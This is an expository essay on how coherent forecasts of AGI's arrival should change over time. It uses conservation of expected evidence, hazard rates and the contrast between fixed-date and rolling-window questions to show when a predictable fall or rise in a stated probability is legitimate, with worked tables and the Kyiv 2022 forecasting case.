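# Fixed-date and rolling-horizon AI forecasts: when a predictable change in the number is legitimate

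## What coherence requires of a forecast that changes over time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. For years, researchers, forecasting platforms and surveys of experts have published probabilities about when it will arrive, if it does. Many of them answer the same question repeatedly, which leaves a record of how their forecasts changed. We can check whether a reasonable forecaster's probabilities could have changed in that way, even before we know whether the forecasts were right.

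What coherence requires depends heavily on how the question is worded. A *fixed-date* question has a deadline on the calendar ("AGI by the end of 2030?"). A *rolling-window* question has a deadline that moves with the day someone asks it ("AGI within ten years?"). A *years-until* question asks how much time remains before the event. Suppose one forecaster answers all three every January, and AGI has not appeared in the meantime.

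| Question | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030? | 34% | 27% | 19% |
| AGI within ten years? | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| How many years until AGI, on average? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first number has almost halved in two years, which looks like a loss of faith. The second has not moved, which looks like inattention. The third has not fallen in those two years, as if the expected arrival of AGI were moving back by a year every year. Which of these should worry a reader?

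All nine answers follow from a single unchanged view about AGI and the fact that another year has passed without it. Other changes, some of them smaller, would indicate a problem, and distinguishing the two kinds takes a little probability theory.

### Credences and conditioning

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, her credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms for credences. Probabilism applies at a single moment. Credences in a set of possibilities that don't overlap and leave nothing out must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Conditionalization applies to change over time. A person who learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should give zero credence to every possibility that E rules out,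 then multiply her other credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

Take someone who gives 20% to AGI before 2030, 30% to AGI in the 2030s, and 50% to later or never. January 2030 comes, there is no AGI, and she has learned nothing else. The first possibility goes to zero. She divides the other two by 0.8, which makes them 37.5% and 62.5%. Their ratio is still three to five, because the evidence did not discriminate between them. In symbols, her new credence in a claim H is her old *conditional* probability of H given E:

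P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

*Conditionalization*, a chapter for a companion to epistemology, traces the norm to the idea that what we believe after learning something should match what we earlier believed on the supposition that it was true. If a forecaster would have said in 2027 "37.5% for the 2030s, supposing nothing happens before then", she should say 37.5% in 2030 if nothing has happened.

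The clause "and nothing else" matters because, as Vovk (2023) points out in *The diachronic Bayesian*, David Lewis's well-known argument for conditioning tacitly relies on a principle of total evidence, under which a person conditions on everything she has learned. For a forecaster, that includes the date and what has not happened by then, so the passage of time can be evidence even in a week with no news.

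The traditional argument for these norms is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true. Similar arguments, known as Dutch book arguments, support conditioning. Some people find this unconvincing, because a person may dislike betting and because losing money is a practical fault rather than a fault in what one believes. A second argument uses distance from the truth instead of money. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275 have a slightly smaller total squared error than 0.75 and 0.30 whether the claim is true or false, so the agent could have done better without knowing anything more.

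A forecaster is *coherent*, in the sense that matters for a record of forecasts, when she obeys both norms.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose the forecaster has some credence in H and will shortly learn whether E is true. Either E holds or it doesn't, and the definition of conditional probability does the rest:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

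The right-hand side of the second line is the average of her two possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and it equals her credence now. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this result that name. LessWrong's wiki entry of the same title lists two older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

A forecaster who gives a claim a 34% chance today, but expects on average to give the same claim 45% next January, has contradicted herself. If she expects that, she should say 45% now.

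The same argument works at every step and for any number of possible findings. Let pₙ be her probability of H given everything she knows at time n. If she keeps what she has learned and conditions on what is new, then the expected value of pₙ₊₁, given what she knows at time n, is pₙ. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. This one is a Doob martingale because its terms are successively better-informed estimates of one fixed quantity, which is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false.

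The rule constrains the *average* of a forecaster's next credence but leaves the likely direction free. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Good news for Macron might take her to 63%, and bad news might take her to 54%. If she thinks good news is twice as likely as bad, the weighted average is 60%. She knows her forecast will probably rise, but she has no reason to raise it now, because the less likely fall is twice the size of the rise.

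Lewis was answering a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky remarked that a better Bayesian watches other people update slowly in predictable directions while her own beliefs follow something like a random walk. Lewis is right about the mathematics, since a symmetric random walk is only one kind of martingale. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a LessWrong post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, asked why beliefs should look like a random walk when the world unfolds in a structured way. In fact they needn't. But sluggish updating also produces a slow crawl in one direction, so Yudkowsky's complaint may still be a fair criticism of some forecasters. As Lewis says, it takes a track record over many questions to tell sluggish updating from sound updating.

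His own rule of thumb, that a credence above 50% will more often rise than fall, also has exceptions. It works when evidence arrives in pieces of roughly equal strength for and against the claim, but it fails for many claims with a deadline. In another of his examples, someone 60% confident that a war will break out by December will most likely be slightly below 60% next week, because most weeks pass without a war breaking out.

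Some technical work also confuses the average update with its direction. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a measure of how rationally language models revise their beliefs, infers from the martingale property that the direction of an update should not be predictable from the prior belief. The property implies only that the average update should be unpredictable. The measure itself is unaffected, because it uses a regression coefficient that depends on average changes.

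### Two conditions

Everything so far applies to confidence in a single claim, which Yudkowsky calls "a fixed proposition". This restriction is easy to overlook when a question's wording stays the same from year to year. "AGI by the end of 2030" is the same claim in 2027 and in 2028, but "AGI within ten years" means by the end of 2036 when asked in January 2027 and by the end of 2037 when asked a year later. Conservation of expected evidence relates the 2027 probability of AGI by the end of 2036 to the 2028 probability of the same claim, but it does not by itself relate either of them to the 2028 probability of AGI by the end of 2037.

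In statistics, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. They separate *fixed-event* sequences, in which every forecast concerns the same observation, from *rolling-event* sequences, in which each forecast concerns a different one. They derive the martingale property for fixed-event sequences and require the forecaster's information to be nested, meaning that each forecast uses at least the information behind the earlier ones. A claim can also change while its deadline stays the same. If a forecaster decides in 2028 that AGI must include robotics, "AGI by the end of 2030" becomes harder to satisfy even though its wording hasn't changed, and we can learn little from a drop in her probability about how well she handles evidence.

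The average must also cover all the ways things could go, including those in which the event happens. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who has three weeks left before an election and wins only if he gets through all of them without a gaffe. The chance of a gaffe is one half each week, so an observer starts with a 1/8 probability that he wins. Her forecast rises to 1/4 after one week without a gaffe, 1/2 after two and 1 after three, but it falls to zero if he slips at any point.

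Across all four possible histories, weighted by their chances, her average credence is 1/8 at the start and 1/8 after every week. Someone who looks only at the campaign without a gaffe might accuse her of being slow to learn, because her credence predictably doubles every week, but that pattern comes from selecting the history in which nothing went wrong.

Forecasts of AGI have the same structure with the sign reversed. Until AGI arrives, any record of forecasts covers only the branch in which it has not arrived (the no-event path). On that path, a coherent forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date tends to fall. The fall balances a jump to 100% that she also thought possible but that the record cannot contain.

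### The arrival date, the survival function and the hazard rate

To say how large such changes should be, it helps to describe a forecaster's whole view of when AGI might come. Let T be the arrival date, which she does not know. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The term "survival" comes from the study of lifespans, where it means that a death has not yet occurred. The probability of arrival by t is 1 − S(t), so anyone who specifies S(t) for every t has answered every fixed-date question.

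The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. With periods of a year, and h₁, h₂ and so on for the hazards of successive years, the survival function is a product:

S(end of year n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

In continuous time the hazard is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls as a share of its current value. S(t) is the exponential of minus the total hazard up to t, so each can be calculated from the other. The hazard is often easier to think about because we can consider one year at a time.

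The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. Suppose there is no AGI at the start of 2027, and a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived before. Seen from the start of 2027, her view of the next four years is this:

| Year | Hazard | Probability that AGI arrives in this year | Probability of no AGI by year's end | Probability of AGI by year's end |
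|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.0% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| 2029 | 10% | 8.1% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 2030 | 10% | 7.3% | 65.6% | 34.4% |

Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. This is less than 40%, the sum of the four yearly chances, because the 10% chance for 2030, for example, applies only if AGI did not arrive in the three years before.

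The nine answers at the start reflect this view, which satisfies conservation of expected evidence. In January 2027, she sees a 10% chance that AGI will arrive by January 2028, in which case her probability for 2030 becomes 100%. She sees a 90% chance that it won't, which would leave three years and a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 27.1%, or 34.4%, the same as her probability in January 2027.

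The 10% figure is an example chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not an estimate. A constant hazard also makes AGI certain to arrive eventually, because 0.9ⁿ, the probability that it hasn't arrived after n years, shrinks towards zero. Forecasters who think AGI may never arrive would reject that, and they need a hazard that falls towards zero over time.

### Coherent and wrong

A second forecaster might put the hazard at 1% a year, which makes her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Both forecasters follow the rules of probability equally well, but at least one of them is badly mistaken about AI.

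Coherence allows many different starting credences (the *prior*), and people with different priors can draw different lessons from the same experience. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after a hundred ravens, all black, some coherent priors make it more likely than before that the next will be black, and others make it less likely. Similarly, one coherent forecaster may take a 2027 without AGI as a sign that AGI is harder than she thought, and lower her hazard for 2028. Another may not, and may give 2028 a higher hazard than 2027 because there will have been another year of research. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible, while objective Bayesians want further constraints but disagree about which.

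Conservation of expected evidence takes its average using the forecaster's *own* probabilities, which complicates judging forecasters by their records. Suppose the first forecaster says 10% a year while the true hazard is 1%. Using her own probabilities, she expects next January's forecast for 2030 to average 34.4%. An observer who knows the true hazard expects 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 27.1%, or about 27.8%. The observer can therefore predict that her forecast will drift down on average, even though she is coherent. Augenblick and Rabin deal with this by assuming that the prior matches the objective probability of the event. That is a reasonable idealisation for their purposes, but when it fails, systematic drift can come from a bad prior as well as from bad updating.

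Wilkinson and Ferro separate the two requirements more formally. For a fixed-event sequence to be calibrated, in their sense, it must be a martingale under the true probabilities, and the final forecast must also match how often the outcomes occur, given the forecasts made. Checking that match takes a collection of cases, because a single forecast has only one outcome to compare it with, and an outcome of "yes" is compatible with both 4% and 34%. A weather service can accumulate thousands of forecasts and outcomes, but AGI will arrive at most once. We can, however, inspect a forecaster's successive answers about AGI now.

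## The probability of AGI by a fixed date

The claim in "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?" stays the same from year to year, so conservation of expected evidence applies to it directly. Even so, a coherent forecaster's answer may well go down every year. The forecaster who sees a 10% chance of AGI in each year starts at 34.4% in January 2027. If AGI does not arrive, her probability falls to 27.1% in January 2028, 19% in January 2029, 10% in January 2030, and zero once 2030 is over. If AGI arrives by the deadline, her probability jumps to 100% and stays there.

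In January 2027 her forecast has a 90% chance of falling 7.3 points, to 27.1%, and a 10% chance of rising 65.6 points, to 100%, so her average revision is zero. The same is true a year later if there is still no AGI, since 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 19% = 27.1%. While there is still no AGI, she is 90% sure each January that her next revision will be downwards, even though the average revision is zero. At the outset, she sees a 65.6% chance that her forecast will fall every year until it reaches zero.

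### The size of the fall

Call her current probability p, her hazard for the coming year h, and her probability after a year with no AGI and no other news p′. Conservation of expected evidence gives:

p = h × 1 + (1 − h) × p′

p′ = (p − h) / (1 − h)

p − p′ = h(1 − p) / (1 − h)

The last line is the fall after a quiet year. If AGI arrives, which has probability h, her figure rises by 1 − p to 100%. The expected rise, h(1 − p), must equal the expected fall. Since the fall happens with probability 1 − h, its size is h(1 − p) / (1 − h). With h at 10% and p at 34.4%, the fall is 0.1 × 0.656 / 0.9, or 7.3 points. The later falls are 8.1, 9 and 10 points, because the lower her figure gets, the further it would have to rise if AGI arrived.

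The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Like her, two other forecasters start at 34%, but they expect AGI at different times within the four years. One has yearly hazards of 20%, 12%, 5% and 2%, perhaps because she thinks current methods will either work soon or stall. The other has the same hazards in reverse order.

| AGI by the end of 2030, if none has arrived | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 |
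|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the chance early | 34% | 18% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Same hazard every year | 34% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| Most of the chance late | 34% | 33% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

All three forecasters are coherent, and the only news any of them has received is that AGI has not arrived. We therefore can't tell whether a forecaster updated correctly just from seeing her probability fall by 16 points in a year, or by one. We also need to know how likely she had thought AGI was to arrive that year.

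If a forecaster never stated h, the chance she gave AGI of arriving during the year, we can calculate it from her forecasts at the start (p) and end (p′) of the year: h = (p − p′) / (1 − p′). If her forecast fell from 34% to 18% and the only news was that AGI hadn't arrived, she must have given it about a 20% chance of arriving that year. If she had said 5%, then either her forecasts were incoherent or she also saw evidence that made AGI by the fixed date less likely.

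Most years bring other news, so p′ is the average of the figures she might hold next January if AGI has not arrived. Good news could leave her above p′, but only if she also thought bad news could leave her below it.

### The dispute over steady movement

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions, estimated the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April. According to *Ukraine Warcasting*, their estimate was as high as 90% on the first day of the war and had fallen to 69% by 28 February. It was 14% on 14 March and, according to *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), 2% a week later.

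The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by this in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), noting that the forecast fell almost every day. If a stock did that for twenty days, he reasoned, somebody would notice and bet on further falls, which would end the pattern. He wondered whether Metaculus was slow to replace old predictions with new ones, but Polymarket, where people bet money, showed the same pattern. A long run of independent lucky events for Ukraine seemed unlikely. Forecasters might have been gradually discovering that Russia was weak, but then they should have anticipated the next day's discovery. He also considered that they were updating too little, or updating too much because of Ukrainian propaganda.

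A reader gave Alexander a better answer, which he added to the post. The reader's example is a forecast of whether a single nucleus of radioactive iodine-131 will decay by 1 April. The forecast declines steadily until the nucleus decays, if it does, and then jumps to 100%. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a reply to Alexander, makes the same point with a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The probability that a zero will come up starts at about 65% and falls after every roll that isn't a zero. If no zero comes up, the last five values are 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and 0%, the same as for AGI by 2030 with a constant hazard of 10%.

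Suppose a trader follows Alexander's suggestion and tries to profit from the trend. In January 2029, a contract that pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is worth $19. The trader has seen the price fall two years running, so she sells at $19 and plans to buy back at $10 next January. She has a 90% chance of making $9 and a 10% chance of losing $81, because the contract will be worth $100 if AGI arrives before then. Her expected profit is zero, so the price can keep falling even though traders expect it to.

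Stocks can behave this way too. The same comment describes a company trading at $100 a share when another firm announces that it will buy the company for $200 a share. The price might jump to $170 and then rise gradually to $200 as the completion date approaches. The remaining gap reflects the chance that the deal collapses, in which case the price drops back to about $100.

Yudkowsky regards slow movement in a predictable direction as a sign of poor updating. Lewis replied to both men in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, first posted in May 2022. He points to questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the death of a head of state. Forecasters routinely lower their figures on such questions as time runs out, which Lewis compares to a financial option losing value as it nears expiry. Those who anticipate the decline by going straight to zero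 will be overconfident.

A steady fall can be rational, but the iodine comparison doesn't show whether the Kyiv forecasters were. If the 69% on 28 February had come from a constant daily hazard, two weeks in which Kyiv held out would have lowered it to about 48%, but it fell to 14%. The forecasters must either have thought that most of the danger lay in the first days or have learned a great deal about the war beyond Kyiv's survival.

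*Ukraine 4 prediction market movement modeling*, another reply to Alexander, uses questions with later deadlines to separate these explanations. On 3 March, Metaculus forecasters gave Kyiv a 60% chance of falling in March, and a new question about whether Russia would control the city on 1 June soon settled at about 72%. If we ignore the possibility that Russia would take the city and then leave, these forecasts imply a 30% chance that Kyiv would fall between April and June if it did not fall in March. By mid-March, this figure was 25%.

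This conditional chance is useful because the passage of time alone can't change it. Supposing that Kyiv survives March already means supposing that it survives the first two weeks, so learning that it did adds nothing. The small drop from 30% to 25% therefore reflects all the other news. The forecasters seem to have expected either a quick Russian victory or a much harder fight, and to have lowered their figure for March mainly because the quick victory hadn't happened. The reply's criticism is that five points was too small an adjustment, given how badly the Russian army was performing. If so, the forecasters were too slow to lower the conditional chance, but their daily reductions to the March figure were roughly right.

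The same check works for AGI. A forecaster with a constant 10% annual hazard gives AGI a 41% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, this conditional probability should still be 41%. If it changes, the forecaster has learned something about AI beyond the fact that AGI didn't arrive that year.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looks for slow updating across Metaculus as a whole by comparing successive daily changes on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Overall, a rise on one day tended to precede a fall on the next, which the post attributes to noise. Questions with many predictions seemed to have slight momentum over one day, but none over two. This is mild evidence against slow updating on questions that play out over weeks. It has little bearing on AGI, where slow forecasters could take years to absorb a piece of evidence and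 each day's share of the movement would be too small to detect.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticises Yudkowsky for implying that he forecasts better than Metaculus without a record to show for it. But some of the remarks it disputes make a narrower complaint about forecasters who had just moved their AGI date earlier, a change that a year without AGI can't justify.

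### Judging only the questions that have been settled

A steady fall in a forecast looks foolish partly because we know how the question turned out. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated questions, each about an event with a 10% chance of happening in each of the next four years. A sound forecaster gives each event a 34.4% chance of happening within the four years. After one year, about 100 of the events have happened and their forecasts stand at 100%, while the other 900 stand at 27.1%. The average over all 1,000 is still 34.4%.

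By the end of the four years, 344 of the events have happened and 656 haven't. If we look only at the 656, every forecast started too high and then fell year after year, so the forecaster appears not to learn from her mistakes. If we look only at the 344, every forecast started too low. Either way, we have selected the questions by their outcomes, and no forecaster could pass such a test without foreknowledge.

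This kind of selection also makes merely overconfident forecasters look good. In an example from Lewis, the consensus gives each of ten events a 90% probability. Those probabilities are correct, and nine of the ten events happen. A bolder forecaster gives each event 99%. She was closer to the truth on nine of the ten questions, and if the consensus rose as evidence came in, it also moved towards her position on those nine, so she seems to see things early. But her Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, is 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus, because her larger error on the event that didn't happen outweighs her gains on the other nine.

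So a person who said 5% for Kyiv at the end of February 2022 may have understood the war better than everyone else, or may say 5% too readily. We can't tell which from one question. The same is true of someone who gave AGI a very low chance by some year that has since passed, and watched other people's figures for that year fall towards hers. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, low numbers will always look best.

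### When the number stays put

A constant figure is harder to justify than a falling one. Suppose the forecaster with the 10% hazard still says 34.4% in January 2028, after a year without AGI. She has three years left, so her hazard must have risen to 13.1% a year, the solution to 1 − (1 − h)³ = 0.344. If she repeats the figure in January 2029, her hazard must have risen to 19%, and by January 2030, with one year left, it must be 34.4%.

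| January | Her figure after quiet years alone | Yearly hazard needed to stay at 34.4% | Most she could have expected, in 2027, to be at 34.4% or above if there was no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 27.1% | 13.1% | 79% |
| 2029 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10.0% | 34.4% | 29% |

To get from 27.1% back up to 34.4% in the first year, she needs only modest evidence, about 1.4 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. An unexpectedly strong AI system might well provide that, so one year with an unchanged forecast isn't remarkable.

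She can't rely on such news every year, though. In January 2027 she knows that if AGI doesn't arrive in the next twelve months, her figure at the end of them must average 27.1%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the year's news will keep her at 34.4%, she must also think there is an even chance that it will lower her to 19.8%. Continued AI progress in 2027 may not be enough to keep her at 34.4% if she already expected it when she gave her first figure. Because she wasn't certain of that progress, seeing it should raise her forecast a little above 27.1%, but not seeing it should have lowered her forecast by enough to preserve the average.

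The last column of the table comes from the same averages. If her figures for January 2030 must average 10% across all the histories without AGI, they can be 34.4% or higher in at most 29% of those histories, because 29% of 34.4% already accounts for the whole 10%. The share can reach 29% only if her figure is zero in all the rest. Someone whose figure for 2030 hasn't moved in three years may have had a run of good news, but she should be able to say what the news was and why it surprised her.

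A forecaster who *plans* to hold the number constant has no such excuse. Suppose she says in January 2027 that her probability will still be 34.4% next January if AGI hasn't arrived, whatever else happens, and that there is a 10% chance it will have arrived. Her expected probability for next January is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4%, or about 41%. She expects her probability to rise, so by her own reckoning 34.4% is too low now.

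A trader could exploit this. He buys the $100 contract from her for $34.40 in January 2027 and offers it back a year later at whatever price she then thinks is fair. If AGI has not arrived, she pays $34.40 and he breaks even. If it has, the contract is worth $100 and he makes $65.60. He can't lose, even though she considered the price fair in both trades.

We should be more lenient about short periods and distant deadlines. A fall of 7.3 points a year is only about 0.6 points a month, which disappears if she rounds to the nearest 5%. As *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* observes, people often revise in larger steps, partly because they only occasionally produce a new number. And a forecaster who gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in a given year should barely lower her forecast when it doesn't. With a hazard of 0.5% for the coming year, the fall from 34.4%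 would be about a third of a point. If she has placed nearly all her probability in 2029 and 2030, we should expect her forecast to stay flat in 2027 and 2028, then drop steeply if 2029 and 2030 also pass without AGI.

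## The probability of AGI within the next ten years

A forecaster who assumes a constant 10% annual hazard for AGI will put the probability of AGI within ten years at 65% in January 2027, and at 65% again in January 2028 if AGI has not arrived by then. The year without AGI lowers her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 from 65.1% to 61.3%. But the ten-year window now also includes 2037, and the chance that AGI arrives in that year brings the total back to 65.1%.

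Conservation of expected evidence applies only to the first change. The second depends on how likely she thinks AGI is in 2037, a year outside the original question. Another forecaster could give the same 65% in January 2027, give AGI the same 10% chance of arriving that year, learn the same things, and coherently answer 62% or 75% in January 2028.

### Beliefs about the present time

Philosophers call a belief *self-locating* if it concerns who or where one is, or what time it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives the example of Gennaro and Hector, who both think "my pants are on fire". On John Perry's account, they are in the same belief-state but believe different claims, because each man's belief is about himself. Someone who thinks "AGI within ten years" every January is likewise in the same state each time, but believes a claim about a different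 ten-year period.

*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) defends a general form of a principle called Reflection, which is closely related to conservation of expected evidence. It requires a person's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold about it. Van Fraassen's example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and updates the figure overnight for the 8 a.m. news. If his own procedures guarantee that the morning figure will be below 20%, whatever data come in, something is wrong with the evening forecast. He says "tomorrow" in the evening and "today" in the morning, but both forecasts are about the same rain. A rolling window keeps the same wording while the event changes, which limits how Reflection applies to it.

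Wolfgang Schwarz, in *When centering matters*, gives a simple case in which Reflection fails. Dark clouds are gathering, and he knows that he will soon have a well-informed belief that it is raining. Yet he shouldn't believe it now. His reasoning is sound, because "it is raining" is false now and will be true later. He suggests that Reflection is safe for claims whose truth-value will not change in the meantime, which he calls stable. "AGI arrives by the end of 2036" is stable, but "AGI arrives within ten years" is not, because it can be false in one year and true in the next.

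The betting argument for Reflection fails at the same point. Van Fraassen, who no longer wants to rest his case on bets, illustrates the argument with a boy called Pierino. Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now, buys three marbles back for nine blocks next year, and ends up eight blocks poorer. He is sure to lose because he buys back what he sold. Suppose a trader tries this on our forecaster, paying her $65.10 for a contract worth $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036. If the next year is quiet, she will pay only $61.30 to buy it back. The contract she would then value at $65.10 is a different one, with a 2037 deadline. The trader has therefore made a fair gamble on AGI arriving in 2027, not a sure profit.

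Losing track of time can cause a predictable change in credence even for stable claims. In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Frank Arntzenius discusses a prisoner who has no clock. A fair coin has determined whether her guard will leave the light on all night (heads) or switch it off at midnight (tails). At half past eleven the light is on either way, but the prisoner can't tell whether midnight has passed. If she thinks there is an even chance that it has, seeing the light on should raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. She could have predicted this at six o'clock, when 1/2 was still the right credence.

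*Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) responds to Arntzenius's examples by focusing on whether the later moment is a *stopping time*, roughly a moment that the person can recognise when it comes. Half past eleven isn't one for a prisoner without a clock. *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (Bradley, 2011) also rejects the Prisoner as a counterexample. It argues that in an important range of cases, learning the time should not affect beliefs whose truth doesn't depend on it.

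Unlike the prisoner, an AGI forecaster can keep track of the date. She will know when January 2028 arrives, so she can't blame losing track of time for a predictable drift in her probability of AGI by a fixed date. But she won't know when she has reached the last January before AGI, and she has no reason to expect her forecast then to equal today's on average.

Philosophers disagree about what should replace conditioning for beliefs about the present. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world*, proposes adding a step that moves "now" forward in every possibility the person is considering. For our forecaster, we first move the ten-year window to 2028–2037. In January 2027 she gives AGI a 58.6% chance of arriving in those years. We then condition on the absence of AGI in 2027 by dividing by 0.9, which gives 65.1%. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz admits he doesn't think anyone has been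 persuaded, largely because many philosophers doubt that any norm directly connects past beliefs to present ones. The dispute makes little difference here, because a forecaster who knows the date can replace "within ten years" with a year and condition in the ordinary way.

### The expected change

To say which way a rolling forecast should move on average, we have to decide what the answer is once AGI exists. Suppose that an arrival that has already happened counts as a yes, so that the probability becomes 100% and stays there. Call the length of the window w and the present date t, and let P₀ stand for the forecaster's probabilities now and P₁ for her probabilities a year from now. Next year's question will have the deadline t + 1 + w. Conservation of expected evidence applies to that deadline as it does to any other:

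expected value of P₁(T ≤ t + 1 + w) = P₀(T ≤ t + 1 + w)

The right-hand side is her probability for a deadline one year later than the one in today's question. We can split it in two:

P₀(T ≤ t + 1 + w) = P₀(T ≤ t + w) + P₀(t + w < T ≤ t + 1 + w)

The first term is today's answer. The second is the probability that AGI arrives in the extra year that next year's question will cover, which can't be negative. So the expected answer next year is at least as high as today's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *submartingale*. The expected answer stays the same only if she is certain that AGI won't arrive in that extra year.

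With the constant 10% hazard, the chance as of January 2027 that AGI arrives in 2037 is 3.5%. The expected answer for January 2028 is therefore 65.1% + 3.5% = 68.6%. Weighting the two possible answers by their probabilities gives the same figure, 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 65.1% = 68.6%.

A forecaster contradicts herself if she expects her ten-year probability of AGI to be lower next year, averaged over everything that might happen. But she may be consistent if she expects it to be lower only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, because in that case the rolling probability can rise or fall.

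### Three hazard shapes

On the no-event path, with no other news, the forecaster's answer at time t is the probability of arrival by t + w, given no arrival by t. In terms of the survival function:

q(t) = 1 − S(t + w) / S(t)

As t increases, both ends of the window move. Differentiating, and using the fact that the hazard h(t) is −S′(t)/S(t), we get:

q′(t) = [S(t + w) / S(t)] × [h(t + w) − h(t)]

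The first bracket is her present probability that the whole window will pass without AGI. It affects the speed of the change but not its direction. The second bracket is the hazard at the far end of the window minus the hazard at the near end. As time passes without AGI, her answer rises if she thinks the hazard is higher at the far end and falls if she thinks it is higher at the near end.

For forecasts made once a year, the corresponding change is:

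change in q = (1 − q) × (hazard of the year that enters − hazard of the year that leaves) / (1 − hazard of the year that leaves)

Three hypothetical forecasters answer "AGI within five years?" in January 2027 and again in January 2028. The first window covers 2027 to 2031, and the second covers 2028 to 2032.

| Yearly chances, 2027 to 2032 | Within five years, January 2027 | Within five years, January 2028, no AGI | By the end of 2031, January 2028, no AGI | Expected five-year answer for January 2028, counting an arrival as 100% |
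|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12% | 26.8% | 34.2% | 25.3% | 35.6% |
| 6% every year | 26.6% | 26.6% | 21.9% | 31.0% |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 18.6% | 27.5% |

All three forecasters start near 27%, then see a year pass without AGI or any other news. One forecast rises by about seven points, one stays the same and one falls by about seven. The first forecaster's ten-year window has dropped a year with a 2% chance of AGI and added one with a 12% chance. The third's has dropped a year with a 10% chance and added one with a 1% chance. All three probabilities of AGI by the old deadline, the end of 2031, have fallen, as they must.

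The first forecaster can expect her number to rise without being incoherent, although she seems to have the defect that van Fraassen found in the weatherman. In January 2027 she says 26.8%, and she knows that next January she will say either 34.2% or 100%, both higher than her present answer. This would be incoherent if the question were about a fixed date. But both of next year's possible answers are about the end of 2032, and her present probability for that date is 35.6%, which lies between them.

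We therefore can't learn much from a single rolling figure about whether a forecaster is updating properly. It might rise without encouraging news because she thinks AGI needs another few years of work, or fall without bad news because she thought current methods would succeed soon or not at all. But the size of the change limits what she could have believed. If the only change is that a year has passed without AGI, a fall from 26.8% to 19.5% requires her to have assigned that year a hazard of at least 9%, since the new window contains all that remains of the old one. A rise from 26.8% to 34.2% requires a hazard of at least 10% for the year added to the end of the window. A forecaster who denies having assigned such a hazard needs to point to news that explains the change. If we had her probability for each year, we could also convert her rolling forecasts into fixed-date ones, which are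 easier to test.

A flat record doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Suppose someone who assumed a constant 10% annual hazard gave a 65% chance of AGI within ten years in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Her forecasts were coherent, but in 1990 they implied only about a 4% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI. Most people would start to doubt the 10% well before then. To represent that doubt, we need a forecaster who is unsure of the hazard and revises her estimate as years pass without AGI.

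### Davidson's model

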